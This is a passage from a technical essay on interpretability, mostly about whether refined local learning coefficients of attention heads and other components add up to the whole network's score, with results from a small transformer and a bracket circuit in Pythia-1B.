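One head can store a phrase such as "prevent … from", but more complicated patterns may require heads in both layers to work in combination. Wang and colleagues suspected that as heads began to combine in this way, they would lose some of the simple phrases they had stored earlier. To look for this loss, they scored the heads against the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can learn only the simpler phrases.

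Early in training, these scores were close to the ordinary ones, but they began to diverge around the third stage. The scores against the one-layer model started to fall for the multigram heads in layer 0 while still rising for those in layer 1. The fall was unexpected because ablation showed that the layer 0 heads helped predict multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads were losing simple phrases and beginning to pass information to the multigram heads in layer 1.

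Ablating the same heads at different points in training revealed examples of such a change. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By the end of training, those words were no longer among the tokens most affected by ablating it. Ablation then damaged the closing of brackets and quotation marks, which is the specialty of head 1:5. Head 0:0 at first predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". Head 1:0 later took over that role, and 0:0 then predicted "ago" only at the end of words such as "Santiago".

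A more direct test used path patching, which measures how much one component affects the predictions through another. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the layer 0 multigram heads with their averages and recorded what head 1:5 then produced. They inserted that output into an otherwise normal run of the model, so any change in the loss had to come through 1:5. On artificial sentences with a quotation inside parentheses, the patch raised the loss from the point in training when they expected the heads to start cooperating. On sentences with simple parentheses, the effect was small by the end of training. This suggests that 1:5 can close a simple bracket without the multigram heads but relies on them when the punctuation is nested.

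They also computed composition scores, which indicate how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head writes to the residual stream. The score is

‖A·B‖ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

where A combines the later head's query and key matrices, B combines the earlier head's value and output matrices, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the fourth stage, the scores between multigram heads in the two layers rose together, while those between multigram heads and induction heads fell. Wang and colleagues call the resulting pattern of cooperation the multigram circuit.

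The composition scores are low. In a model of this width, two matrices with unrelated directions would score about 1/√256, or 0.06, and the plotted scores for the layer 0 multigram heads range from roughly 0.02 to 0.08. Their rise together at the expected time is better evidence of cooperation than their level.

The refined LLC provided the clue, and the other methods tested it. Jesse Hoogland, a co-author, described the work similarly when Filan interviewed him for the podcast episode *38.2*. He said that signs of information moving between layers can start an investigation, but that the team still used ablations and composition scores to verify the cooperation. He added, "We still don't fully understand this model."

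### Other training runs and a larger model

Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three new random seeds. Every model developed a current-token head and at least one previous-token head and one induction head. Two of the four models, counting the original, had only one of each. In some runs the whole-network LLC never showed the decline that marks the third stage in the original, but the multigram heads' scores always began to fall after the second stage.

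They then applied the groups found in the original run to the new curves. In layer 1, the division into two groups picked out exactly the induction heads in all three new models. Choosing the right number of heads at random would do this about once in 1,800 attempts. This is stronger evidence than the original clustering, because the groups came from a different model. The layer 0 groups transferred less well, since the division into two separated the previous-token and current-token heads from the rest in two of the new models but not in the third. The evidence for the multigram circuit from path patching and composition scores comes from the original run.

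A further check used Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters. Comparing each head's score on code with its score on the Pile singled out the model's only previous-token head. In the next layer, the same comparison separated the induction heads from the others, with one exception. Pythia-70m is still far smaller than Pythia-1B, which Ji and colleagues used for a later test.

In all of these models, the architecture defined the components, so the results do not show how informative the score would be for a component whose boundaries researchers first had to find.

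### Whether simpler measurements would have done as well

Wang and colleagues compared the refined LLC with measurements based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The trace of the Hessian is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and its rank is the number of directions in which the curvature is nonzero.

For the whole network, the Hessian trace showed the transitions from the first stage to the second and from the third to the fourth, but not the one from the second to the third. It also kept rising after the fourth stage, when the LLC had mostly stopped. For individual heads, it partly distinguished the types, but its curves were noisier than those of the refined LLC, and head 1:6 could plausibly have been grouped with the multigram heads. The results on code were inconclusive. The trace of the Fisher matrix, computed only for the whole network, had a similar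 shape but was noisier. The Hessian trace needs much less tuning than the LLC.

At the end of training, the Hessian traces ranked the heads similarly to the refined LLCs. Wang and colleagues consider this agreement meaningful because the methods work differently. The trace uses second derivatives at one setting of the weights, while the LLC estimate uses slopes at many nearby settings. But their sampler settings make some agreement likely. With nβ at 30 and γ at 200, a direction of low curvature μ adds about 0.075μ to the estimate from an ideal sampler. If most of a head's curvature is in such directions, its estimated score is close to 0.075 times its Hessian trace. This proportionality fails for steep directions, which each add at most 1/2 to the ideal sampler's estimate.

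In theory, the rank should be a better comparison, because half the rank is a lower bound on the true LLC. Wang and colleagues estimated it only for the whole network and considered the results inconclusive. One version of the estimate counted more than 8,300 directions with a curvature above 500. Unless large negative curvatures offset them, these directions would give a trace of over 4 million, but the traces reported on the training data are around 100,000 at most, so the count is probably wrong. The method approximates a sharp cutoff with a smooth curve, and a tiny error for each of 3 million weights could add up to thousands of spurious directions.

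Wang and colleagues also compared the refined LLC with three kinds of ablation. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average, and resampling ablation replaces it with its output on a different, randomly chosen text. All three take less computation than the refined LLC, and Wang and colleagues found that resampling distinguished the types of head most clearly.

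Ablation and the refined LLC made different heads stand out. Under ablation, head 0:0 stood out for much of training, apparently because it initially attended to spaces, but its refined LLC curve resembled those of the other layer 0 multigram heads. The induction head 1:6 and the current-token head were easier to recognize from their refined LLCs than from ablation.

By the end of training, however, ranking the heads by resampling ablation gave very nearly the same order as ranking them by refined LLC. Importance and complexity are different properties, but the heads that store the most phrases in this model may also matter most to the loss. If so, either property could explain the order. Separating the two would require heads that matter equally to the loss but have stored different amounts.

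## Why the scores of the parts do not add up to the score of the whole

Wang and colleagues compared the scores of attention heads with one another, which does not require the scores to add up. They do need to add up if we want to work out how much of a network's complexity belongs to each part. Hubinger's toy analysis of scheming, for example, treats a network's complexity as the sum of the complexities of its world model, optimization procedure and goal. The refined LLC can be computed for any set of weights, but the values for the parts often do not sum to the LLC of the whole network. Loss functions with only two or three weights show why.

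### When the scores add

The LLCs of two sets of weights, U and V, add when the loss, measured from its minimum, is f(u) + g(v) and neither term is ever negative. If the total is below a tolerance ε, both terms are below ε, and if both terms are below ε/2, the total is below ε. The volume of settings with total loss below ε therefore lies between the product of the volumes for U and V at tolerance ε/2 and their product at tolerance ε. If the volume for U shrinks like ε^λ₁ and the volume for V like ε^λ₂, the joint volume shrinks like ε^(λ₁+λ₂), so the joint LLC is λ₁ + λ₂. For example, the loss u² + v⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

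Mathematicians call the LLC a real log canonical threshold. Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, proves a general version of this rule, in which the thresholds of two systems of equations add if the systems share no variables.

A network whose loss splits in this way is modular in a strong sense, because changing one part never affects how much a change to the other part changes the loss. Wang and colleagues' definition of the refined LLC does not require this property, but interpreting a part's score as its share of the total requires something like it.

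The scores can add even when the loss does not split exactly into separate terms for each part. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) shows that any loss lying between two positive multiples of a sum of squares has the same LLC as that sum. The loss u² + uv + v² contains the mixed term uv, but it always lies between (1/2)(u² + v²) and (3/2)(u² + v²). Its LLC is therefore 1, and each weight scores 1/2 with the other frozen. The scores add despite the interaction because no change to one weight can fully cancel a change to the other.

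There is a tentative reason to expect some modularity in trained networks. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) give a heuristic argument in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that modular networks are likely to be more degenerate than others. If training favours degenerate solutions, it may also favour modular ones, though both steps are uncertain.

### Two scores for the same part

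The weight-refined LLC of V could be called its frozen score, since every weight outside V stays frozen. Another natural measure is the marginal contribution of V, which is the LLC of the whole network minus the LLC of the network with V held fixed:

marginal contribution of V = λ(whole) − λ(U)

Here λ(U) is the frozen score of everything except V. The frozen score of V measures how precisely its weights must be set when all other weights are held fixed, while the marginal contribution of V measures how much the total score rises when V is allowed to vary along with the rest.

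When the loss splits into separate terms, the two measures agree. Otherwise they can differ, and with two parts the difference is the same for both:

frozen score of V − marginal contribution of V = λ(U) + λ(V) − λ(whole)

The right-hand side is the amount by which the sum of the frozen scores exceeds the total. The table gives both measures for four losses, with all weights trained to 0.

| Loss | Whole | Frozen scores | Marginal contributions |
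|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | u: 1/2, v: 1/2 | u: 1/2, v: 1/2 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | u: 1/2, v: 1/2 | u: 0, v: 0 |
| u²v² | 1/2 | u: 0, v: 0 | u: 1/2, v: 1/2 |
| (y + x²)² | 1/2 | x: 1/4, y: 1/2 | x: 0, y: 1/4 |

### Parts that can compensate for each other

With the loss (u + v)², the settings within tolerance ε form a diagonal strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so the LLC is 1/2. If v is frozen at 0, the loss is u² and u's score is also 1/2, as is v's when u is frozen at 0. These two scores sum to 1, twice the LLC of the whole. Ji and colleagues, who give this example, explain that both weights constrain the same direction of the output.

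The marginal contributions, by contrast, add up to less than the LLC of the whole network. Once v can vary, letting u vary as well adds nothing to the LLC, because a change in v can cancel any change in u. The same holds with u and v swapped, so each weight has a marginal contribution of 0, although the whole network has an LLC of 1/2. Two attention heads that always write the same signal to the residual stream would behave this way, because later layers receive only the sum of what they write.

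Compensation also happens inside a single head. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, a head's value and output matrices affect the network only through their product. A simpler system with this property is the low-rank linear network in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025). It multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂, passing through r intermediate numbers on the way from d inputs to d outputs. For any invertible r × r matrix G, replacing W₂ with W₂G and W₁ with G⁻¹W₁ leaves the product unchanged. The LLC is

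r(2d − r)/2

With d = 100 and r = 10, the two matrices together score 950. Each matrix contains 1,000 weights, and the loss constrains all of them when the other matrix is frozen at a value of full rank, so each has a frozen score of 500. These scores sum to 1,000, which is 50 more than the score of the whole. The excess is half the number of entries in G, because each entry is a way of changing one matrix that the other can undo. The marginal contribution of each matrix is 450.

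The error is about 5% here, but it grows with r. At r = 100, the LLC is 5,000 while the frozen scores sum to 10,000. In the model that Wang and colleagues studied, the value and output matrices of a head have d = 256 and r = 32. Each matrix could score at most 4,096 separately, for a sum of 8,192, but together they could score at most 7,680 if they have full rank.

### Parts that matter only together

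The loss u²v² has the reverse problem. Each weight scores 0 when the other is frozen at 0, but the LLC of the whole is 1/2, which also follows from Lin's general formula for products of powers. The frozen scores therefore add up to 0, while the marginal contributions are 1/2 each and add up to 1, twice the LLC of the whole.

Ji and colleagues show how such a loss can arise from a backup mechanism. Suppose a network's output is a + b − ab, and the weights a and b are both trained to 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. If u and v are the distances of a and b from 1, the squared error is exactly u²v². Ablating one weight at a time would suggest that neither matters, and so would their frozen scores.

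Another example comes from networks with more hidden units than the task requires, which Kurumadani (2026) studies in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*. Suppose a surplus unit has ten input weights and three output weights, all zero. While the output weights stay at zero, the unit cannot affect the network's output, so its input weights have a frozen score of 0. While the input weights stay at zero, the unit's activation is zero, so its output weights also score 0. If all thirteen weights can vary, the loss near zero is roughly proportional to the squared length of the input weights times the squared length of the output weights. The LLC is then 3/2, which agrees with Kurumadani's bound.

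This failure occurs under narrower conditions than compensation does. With the loss u²v², it occurs only where both weights are exactly 0. If training had instead ended at u = 0 and v = 2, u would score 1/2 and v would score 0, which add up to the LLC of the whole. Trained weights are rarely exactly 0, but if v had ended at 0.001 instead of 2, it could be distinguished from 0 only at extremely small tolerances, and an estimate at ordinary settings would be close to the one for u = v = 0.

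### A part with a different shape from the whole

The loss (y + x²)² is not symmetric in its weights x and y. If we replace y with the new coordinate u = y + x², the loss becomes u², which has an LLC of 1/2. If we instead freeze y at 0, the loss is x⁴, so the score of x is 1/4.

Calculating frozen scores from the rank of the Fisher matrix can give wrong answers. At the trained weights, a small change in x has no first-order effect on y + x², so the matrix has a zero for x. Half the rank gives the correct score of 1/2 for the whole network, but for x alone it gives 0 instead of 1/4. Ji and colleagues conclude that the rank at a single point is not enough to determine a component's score.

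A part can even have a higher score than the whole. Jaudon gives an example that becomes a valid loss once squared:

(x² + y² + z² + w³)²

With w frozen at 0, the loss is the fourth power of the distance from the origin in three dimensions. The settings within tolerance ε form a ball of radius ε^(1/4), whose volume is proportional to ε^(3/4), so the LLC of x, y and z together is 3/4. When w can vary too, it can cancel whatever x, y and z contribute, and the LLC of the whole is only 1/2. The marginal contribution of w is therefore −1/4, which means that adding this weight makes the solution simpler as measured by the LLC.

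Jaudon notes that this cannot happen with the corresponding threshold for complex numbers, which never rises when a function is restricted to a slice. Ordinary networks have real weights, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them. So in general, a component's frozen score is neither an upper nor a lower limit on its share of the total.

### The quadratic case

The relationship between the scores of the parts and the whole is more orderly when the loss is quadratic. More generally, Ji and colleagues prove that the LLC is half the rank of the Fisher matrix if (1) the loss is the KL divergence from the trained network's own predictions and (2) the number of independent ways the weights can change the predictions stays constant near the trained values. The second condition has to hold separately for each component. For example, the loss (y + x²)² meets it for the whole network but not for x alone.

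Arrange the Fisher matrix F so that the weights in U come first and those in V come second. It then has four blocks. F_UU and F_VV describe each part separately, while F_UV and F_VU describe how they interact. If the condition holds for each set of weights that varies, then

frozen score of V = ½ · rank(F_VV)

marginal contribution of V = ½ · rank(F_VV − F_VU · F_UU⁻¹ · F_UV)

If F_UU has no inverse, a generalized inverse takes its place. The matrix in the second formula, called the Schur complement, describes the curvature that remains after the other weights have compensated as much as they can. If the weights in V move by a fixed amount and the weights in U then move to wherever they reduce the loss the most, the Schur complement gives the loss that is left.

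For u² + uv + v², the curvature along v is 2 when u is frozen. If u can move, the loss is lowest when u moves half as far as v in the opposite direction, which reduces the loss from v² to ¾v² and the curvature from 2 to 1.5. The rank is still 1, so the marginal contribution equals the frozen score. For (u + v)², moving u as far as v in the opposite direction cancels the change entirely, so the remaining curvature (the Schur complement) and the marginal contribution are both 0.

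Another way to picture this is to consider the directions in which each weight can move the network's predictions. The frozen score is half the number of independent directions that a component can produce, while the marginal contribution is half the number that the rest of the network cannot produce without it. A direction that several components share counts once for the whole network, several times in the sum of the frozen scores, and not at all in the sum of the marginal contributions. It follows that

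sum of marginal contributions ≤ LLC of the whole ≤ sum of frozen scores

Where the weights don't overlap, the LLC is a simple count in which each weight that the loss constrains adds 1/2. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* studies a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions, where its solutions form polygons. The LLC rises from 7 for the pentagon to 8.5 for the hexagon because the loss constrains three more weights.

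A network can pass from one regime to the other as it grows. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives the LLC of networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. With d inputs and p outputs, each neuron has d + p weights but contributes at most d + p − 1 directions, because multiplying its input weights by a nonzero constant and dividing its output weights by the square of that constant leaves the network's output unchanged. The total number of directions can't exceed p · d(d + 1)/2, the dimension of the space of functions the network could represent.

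With ten inputs and five outputs, each neuron contributes 14 directions and has a frozen score of 7. The limit is 275 directions, which corresponds to an LLC of 137.5. The next table applies the formula to networks of three sizes, assuming the neurons have no special relationship to one another.

| Hidden neurons | Sum of marginal contributions | LLC of the whole | Sum of frozen scores |
|---|---|---|---|
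| 10 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 90 | 137.5 | 140 |
| 30 | 0 | 137.5 | 210 |

With ten neurons, the scores add up exactly, even though every neuron writes to the same five outputs. With 30 neurons, holding any one of them fixed would not change the LLC, because the others can already produce every available direction. Every neuron still has a frozen score of 7, so that score can't be used to tell whether a neuron is in the first network or the third. Cullen and colleagues add that the total can also be lower than the formula gives if some neurons duplicate others.

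### Estimates can hide the overlap or exaggerate it

The inequality for frozen scores also applies to estimates from an ideal sampler when the loss is quadratic. Ji and colleagues prove that the estimate for a group of components is never more than the sum of the estimates for its members, if all the estimates use the same localization and temperature. The group's estimate is strictly less than the sum if the components interact at all. Ji and colleagues also measured the gap between the two for a group of heads in a billion-parameter model.

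The size of this gap depends on the sampler settings as well as on the network. Consider the loss

(u + v)² + δ(u − v)²

with δ equal to one millionth. The small second term means that v can no longer quite cancel a change in u. In exact terms, the LLC of the whole is 1, each weight scores 1/2, and the scores add. The estimates below assume an ideal sampler with nβ at 30.

| Localization strength γ | Estimate for the whole | Sum of the separate estimates |
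|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| True value | 1 | 1 |

With the weaker localization, the estimates differ by a factor of two even though the true scores add exactly. The second term barely affects the sampler, so the estimates come out as if the weights could fully compensate for each other. For many purposes, these estimates are more useful than the true scores. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that interpretability research should treat nearly identical functions as the same. They propose measuring the exponent at a chosen tolerance instead of letting the tolerance shrink to zero, though they consider how to choose it an open problem. In this example, the exponent is about 1/2 at tolerances well above one millionth and approaches 1 far below that.

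Strong localization can hide overlap between components. Where curvatures are low, it makes the estimate nearly proportional to the trace of the Fisher matrix, which always equals the sum of the traces of the diagonal blocks, whether or not the components interact. For the loss 0.01(u + v)², the true scores of the two weights sum to twice the LLC of the whole, but at γ = 200 the estimate for the whole is within half a percent of the sum of the separate estimates. If the estimated scores of a network's heads nearly add up at such settings, that is poor evidence that the heads are modular.

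### Forcing the scores to add

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a standard way to divide a total among participants whose contributions overlap. To apply it to the LLC, one would start with every component frozen, release them one at a time, and credit each with the resulting change in the LLC. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of release. The credits in each order sum to the LLC of the whole, so the Shapley values do too.

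With only two components, a component's Shapley value is the average of its frozen score and its marginal contribution. For (u + v)², whichever weight is released first receives 1/2 and the other receives 0, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4. For (y + x²)², the Shapley values are 1/8 for x and 3/8 for y.

This only illustrates how someone could force the scores of the parts to add up to the score of the whole. Ji and colleagues instead use Shapley values to divide the changes in a component's Fisher trace during training among its own weights, earlier weights and later ones.

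Shapley values add up to the score of the whole, but they lose information about how the weights interact. For u²v², the weight released first receives 0 and the second receives 1/2, so each again averages 1/4. Two weights that can fully compensate for each other therefore get the same Shapley values as two weights that have no effect on the loss unless both change. The frozen scores and marginal contributions distinguish these cases.

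A component's share also depends on how we divide the rest of the network into components. If the loss is (u + v₁ + v₂)², u's share is 1/4 when v₁ and v₂ count as one component and 1/6 when they count as two, although the network has not changed. Shares can also be negative. In Jaudon's example, w's share is −1/24 when x, y and z count as one component.

The calculation would also take a lot of compute. An exact division among the 16 heads of the model that Wang and colleagues studied would require the LLC for all 65,536 possible sets of released heads. Sampling some of the orders would take less compute but add its own error to that of the LLC estimates.

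### The parts depend on the coordinates

Changing the coordinates used to describe a network can make the scores of its parts add up to the score of the whole. For the loss (u + v)², let p = u + v and q = u − v. The loss is now p², so p scores 1/2, q scores 0, and their sum is the LLC of the whole. The network and its set of good settings are unchanged, but the overlap between u and v is now a direction, q, that has no effect on the loss.

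The LLC of the whole network stays the same under this change. Lau and colleagues explain that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches or compresses small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. This can change the volume within a given tolerance, but not the exponent with which that volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases. Jaudon proves that the threshold also stays the same under changes that are not smooth, as long as they and their inverses stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor.

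A component's frozen score can change under this change of coordinates, because the new coordinates mix the component with the rest. Scoring u means moving u while holding v fixed, but scoring p means moving p while holding q fixed, which moves u and v by equal amounts.

The frozen score of V depends on what it means to hold U fixed, while the marginal contribution of V depends on what it means to hold V fixed. Redefining the coordinates of U by mixing in some of V, while leaving those of V alone, may change the frozen score of V but will not change its marginal contribution. If we instead mix some of U into the coordinates of V, the marginal contribution may change but the frozen score will not.

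For a quadratic loss, there are always coordinates in which the scores add. The eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix give one such set of coordinates, since the loss is a sum of separate squares along these directions. Each direction with positive curvature scores 1/2 and the others score 0. But this doesn't show that the network is modular in any useful sense, because an eigenvector can involve weights from every layer, and the resulting parts might not correspond to anything a researcher could recognize as a head, a circuit or a goal.

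When the architecture doesn't set the boundaries between parts, researchers would need an independent reason to prefer one set of coordinates. Bushnaq and colleagues propose describing a network's internal activity in what they call the interaction basis, which removes certain kinds of degeneracy and, they expect, leaves fewer interactions between the parts. This basis could be used to choose the parts before scoring them, but a basis for a network's activity does not by itself determine which weights belong to each part.

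## A comparison with a known circuit in a billion-parameter model

Component scores can mislead in losses with two or three weights, but such small examples don't show what happens in a large trained network. Ji and colleagues compared the scores with a circuit in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They identified the circuit by intervening on the network, without measuring complexity. They then measured all 144 components that the architecture defines (eight attention heads and one MLP in each of 16 layers) at 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

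### The bracket task

The network reads a string of brackets and has to predict the next closing bracket. In a correctly nested string, each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket that is still open. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) gives "[()]" as a valid string and "([)]" as invalid. The main tests used four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep, with 5,475 closing brackets to predict.

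A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open. It adds each opening bracket to the top of the stack and removes the top one whenever a bracket closes. The next closing bracket must match the one on top. Researchers can therefore calculate exactly what a network following this algorithm should represent at each position, such as the depth of the stack or the type of bracket on top.

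Pythia-1B is only moderately good at this. At the end of training, its most probable next token is the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are also legal at 89% of the tested positions. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

A researcher can know the algorithm without knowing how the network solves the task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied transformers whose internal activity could be read to recover information about the nesting. The transformers' behaviour depended more on whether each closing bracket attended to the top of the stack than on the directions that held this information. A researcher who only looked for readable information could therefore identify the wrong mechanism.

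### How the circuit was found and tested

Ji and colleagues ablated each component in turn. They also started from an ablated network and restored components one at a time, always choosing the most helpful one, until they had recovered 80% of the contrast. The contrast is the difference between the network's raw scores for the correct closing bracket and for a randomly chosen wrong one. They then used attention patterns, path patching and other tests to help assign roles to 26 components.

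| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current bracket | The MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | The MLPs of layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read the required type | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Convert the type to a closing bracket | The MLP of layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | The MLPs of layers 13 to 15 |

To test these roles, they looked for directions in the residual stream that represent the stack. They found a 24-dimensional subspace, with four dimensions for each of six positions in the stack, and removed it from the outputs of the components that update the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%, so the drop came from losing these particular directions.

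A similar test targeted the three dimensions that distinguish the four closing brackets. Removing these dimensions from 15 components that write to them reduced accuracy to 39.3%, compared with at least 60.4% when random subspaces were removed.

This is strong evidence that the network uses something like a stack. The boundary of the circuit is less certain, because seven of the 11 heads in the second test are not among the 26 components. When the researchers restricted the outputs of 24 components to the directions they had identified, the network kept 76.3% of its contrast, so the account leaves out part of the computation.

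### The sampler left the region it was meant to measure

A sampler can measure how precisely a component's weights must be set only if the network can still do the task with the sampled weights. If the sampler moves the weights too far for that, the average loss mostly reflects how badly a broken network predicts.

Ji and colleagues therefore defined a region of acceptable changes. Inside it, the network's predictions differ from the original's by a KL divergence of at most 0.02, its loss changes by at most 0.1, and its accuracy changes by at most two percentage points. The region also limits the change in each weight matrix to half the typical size of its weights, measured by their root mean square.

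They then ran the usual SGLD sampler on five components and on the whole network, at four checkpoints, with two chains each. Their settings, including a localization strength γ of 100, came from a standard software library. The median chain ended with its weights displaced by 2.96 or 6.88 times their typical size, depending on the step size. None of the 48 chains ended inside the region at any setting.

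The cause is the noise in each update. After s steps of size ε, the noise moves each weight by about √(εs), which is 0.04 for 160 steps of size 0.00001. This was several times the size of a typical weight, and the push from the loss was less than half a percent as large as the noise. Running the chain longer would not have helped, because at a localization strength of 100, a weight that the loss does not constrain can drift by about 1/√100, or 0.1.

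The resulting scores made little sense as LLCs. At the smaller step size, the median estimates were −172 and −544 for the two inverse temperatures tested. These runs used the loss on the actual closing brackets, so the trained weights were not at a minimum of that loss. The sampler improved the network's performance on the test strings while damaging its other predictions.

Stronger localization can keep the weights within about 5% of their typical size, but this takes a γ of roughly 700,000, at which the loss has almost no influence on the samples. The samples are then close to what the prior (the localization term) would produce alone, which is random noise of a fixed size around the trained weights. By the formula for quadratic losses, with nβ at 636, a direction would need a curvature of about 1,100 to contribute even half its true value. The average loss still indicates how sensitive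 the network is to random changes, but it is a poor measure of how many directions the loss constrains.

Other researchers have used different settings at this scale. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) sampled a model with 9 billion weights using a γ of 50,000 and a much smaller step size. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* used a γ of 300 for Pythia-1B, with its preconditioned sampler. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights and found that a preconditioned sampler recovered the known LLCs best. The failure in Pythia-1B is therefore good evidence against the settings tested, but not against every published estimate.

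LLC estimates still depend on the settings, even with better samplers. Cullen and colleagues repeatedly estimated one trained network's LLC while changing only the sampler, and the estimate varied steadily with the logarithm of γ. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, argues that the radius of localization is part of what such a procedure measures, and that the result can be interpreted as an LLC only under further conditions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, and lists these unrealistic values among the method's problems.

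### Measuring curvature directly

Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the size of the weight changes. They made random changes to one component at a time, kept only those inside the region, and used the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions as the loss. They expressed each change relative to the typical size of the weights at the end of training.

Inside the region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. For changes of 2.5% of the typical weight size, the average loss was within 0.04% of the Fisher matrix's prediction. The researchers could therefore calculate what an ideal sampler would return at any temperature directly from the curvatures in the Fisher matrix. They checked the correction for the non-quadratic part of the loss at one of the higher inverse temperatures, and its median was 0.032% of the score.

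Constraints that don't appear in the Fisher matrix, such as the one a loss of w⁴ puts on w, therefore made almost no difference to the scores in Pythia-1B at the scales measured.

### Effect size and number of constraints

The study separates three quantities that all come from curvature.

- The Fisher trace is the sum of the curvatures over all directions in the component's weights. It measures how much small random changes to the weights affect the predictions. Ji and colleagues report half this sum.
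- The gain Fisher is the curvature along a single direction, in which the component's whole output becomes slightly larger or smaller.
- The direction count is the score an ideal sampler would return at a very high inverse temperature. It is roughly half the number of directions whose curvature exceeds a small cutoff, which was one millionth in the main comparison.

The direction count is the closest of the three to the LLC. A component with 100 directions of curvature 1 has the same Fisher trace as a component with one direction of curvature 100, but their LLCs are 50 and 1/2.

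Ji and colleagues use a model with one weight to show why the number of constraints differs from the size of a component's effect. The model's output follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean sθ, where θ is the weight, trained to 1, and s is a fixed positive number. The KL divergence from the trained model is

K(θ) = ½ · s² · (θ − 1)²

The LLC is 1/2 for every value of s because the loss constrains one direction quadratically. Ablating the weight (setting θ to 0) changes the predictions by s²/2.

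| s | LLC | Half the Fisher trace | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 50 | 50 |

The effect grows by a factor of 10,000 from the top row to the bottom, while the complexity does not change. The Fisher trace matches the effect here because there is only one direction to move in. A head in Pythia-1B has about 2.1 million weights, and its trace sums the curvature over all those directions, whereas ablation moves the head's output in only one. The trace and the effect of ablation can therefore differ in a real component.

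The direction count depends on the cutoff. In Pythia-1B, lowering the cutoff tenfold near the value used raised the count about fourfold, and the same change at lower cutoffs raised it even more. The curvatures have no gap separating constrained directions from free ones. The count can be compared between components at a fixed cutoff, but it never leveled off at a value that could be called the component's LLC.

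### Scores and ablation effects at the end of training

Ji and colleagues estimated a score for each component at the final checkpoint, using a sampler that rejects some proposed moves according to their loss. They compared the scores with the KL divergence caused by ablating each component. The rank correlation was 0.64 overall, 0.51 among the 128 heads and 0.80 among the 16 MLPs. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put components in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated.

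Components with higher scores tended to have larger effects. But at the temperature and radius used, the scores ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (rank correlation 0.997). The result therefore shows that components whose weights are more sensitive tend to have larger effects. It provides little evidence about whether these components have more constrained directions, which is what matters for complexity.

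The correlation also depended on the units of the weights. It rose from 0.64 to 0.86 when the researchers made random changes of the same absolute size to every weight, instead of scaling the changes to each matrix. The switch also altered the overall size of the changes, so the units may not explain the whole difference.

### Changes during training

A stronger test is whether a component's geometry and its effect change at the same time. For each component, the researchers compared changes in the two between neighbouring checkpoints, after adjusting for the network's loss on the task, the size of the weights and the training step. The table gives the median correlations between changes in each quantity and changes in the effect of ablation. The last column uses the median effect across all components instead of the component's own effect.

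| Quantity | All 144 | 26 in the circuit | 118 others | Against the median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Direction count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

The Fisher trace had a correlation of 0.51, and the result for a panel of 33 components was almost unchanged on a separate set of strings. Most traces fell and later rose together, so much of the correlation reflects a trend across the whole model. A component's trace followed the median effect nearly as well as it followed the component's own effect. There was still some connection specific to each component, since for 82% of components the trace matched the component's own effect better than it typically matched the effects of others.

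Much of the change in a component's trace also came from outside the component. Ji and colleagues built hybrid networks that combined weights from different checkpoints, and used Shapley values to divide up the changes. Later parts of the network accounted for 44%, earlier parts for 35%, and the component's own weights for 21%. Late in training the traces rose, but the median component's own weights would have lowered its trace, so the rise did not come from the component itself becoming more complex.

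The gain Fisher follows each component's own effect very closely. This is not very surprising, because ablation reduces a component's output to zero and the gain Fisher measures the effect of changing the same output slightly. The gain Fisher is a useful measure of importance, but it covers only one direction, so it cannot measure how much the component has stored.

The 0.09 for the direction count is the most informative result for complexity. Outside the circuit, components whose effects grew also tended to gain constrained directions, but there was almost no such relationship inside it. Ji and colleagues conclude that a circuit component's effect grows mostly along directions that the loss already constrained. The same thing happens in the one-weight example when s increases, since the component matters more without any more constraints.

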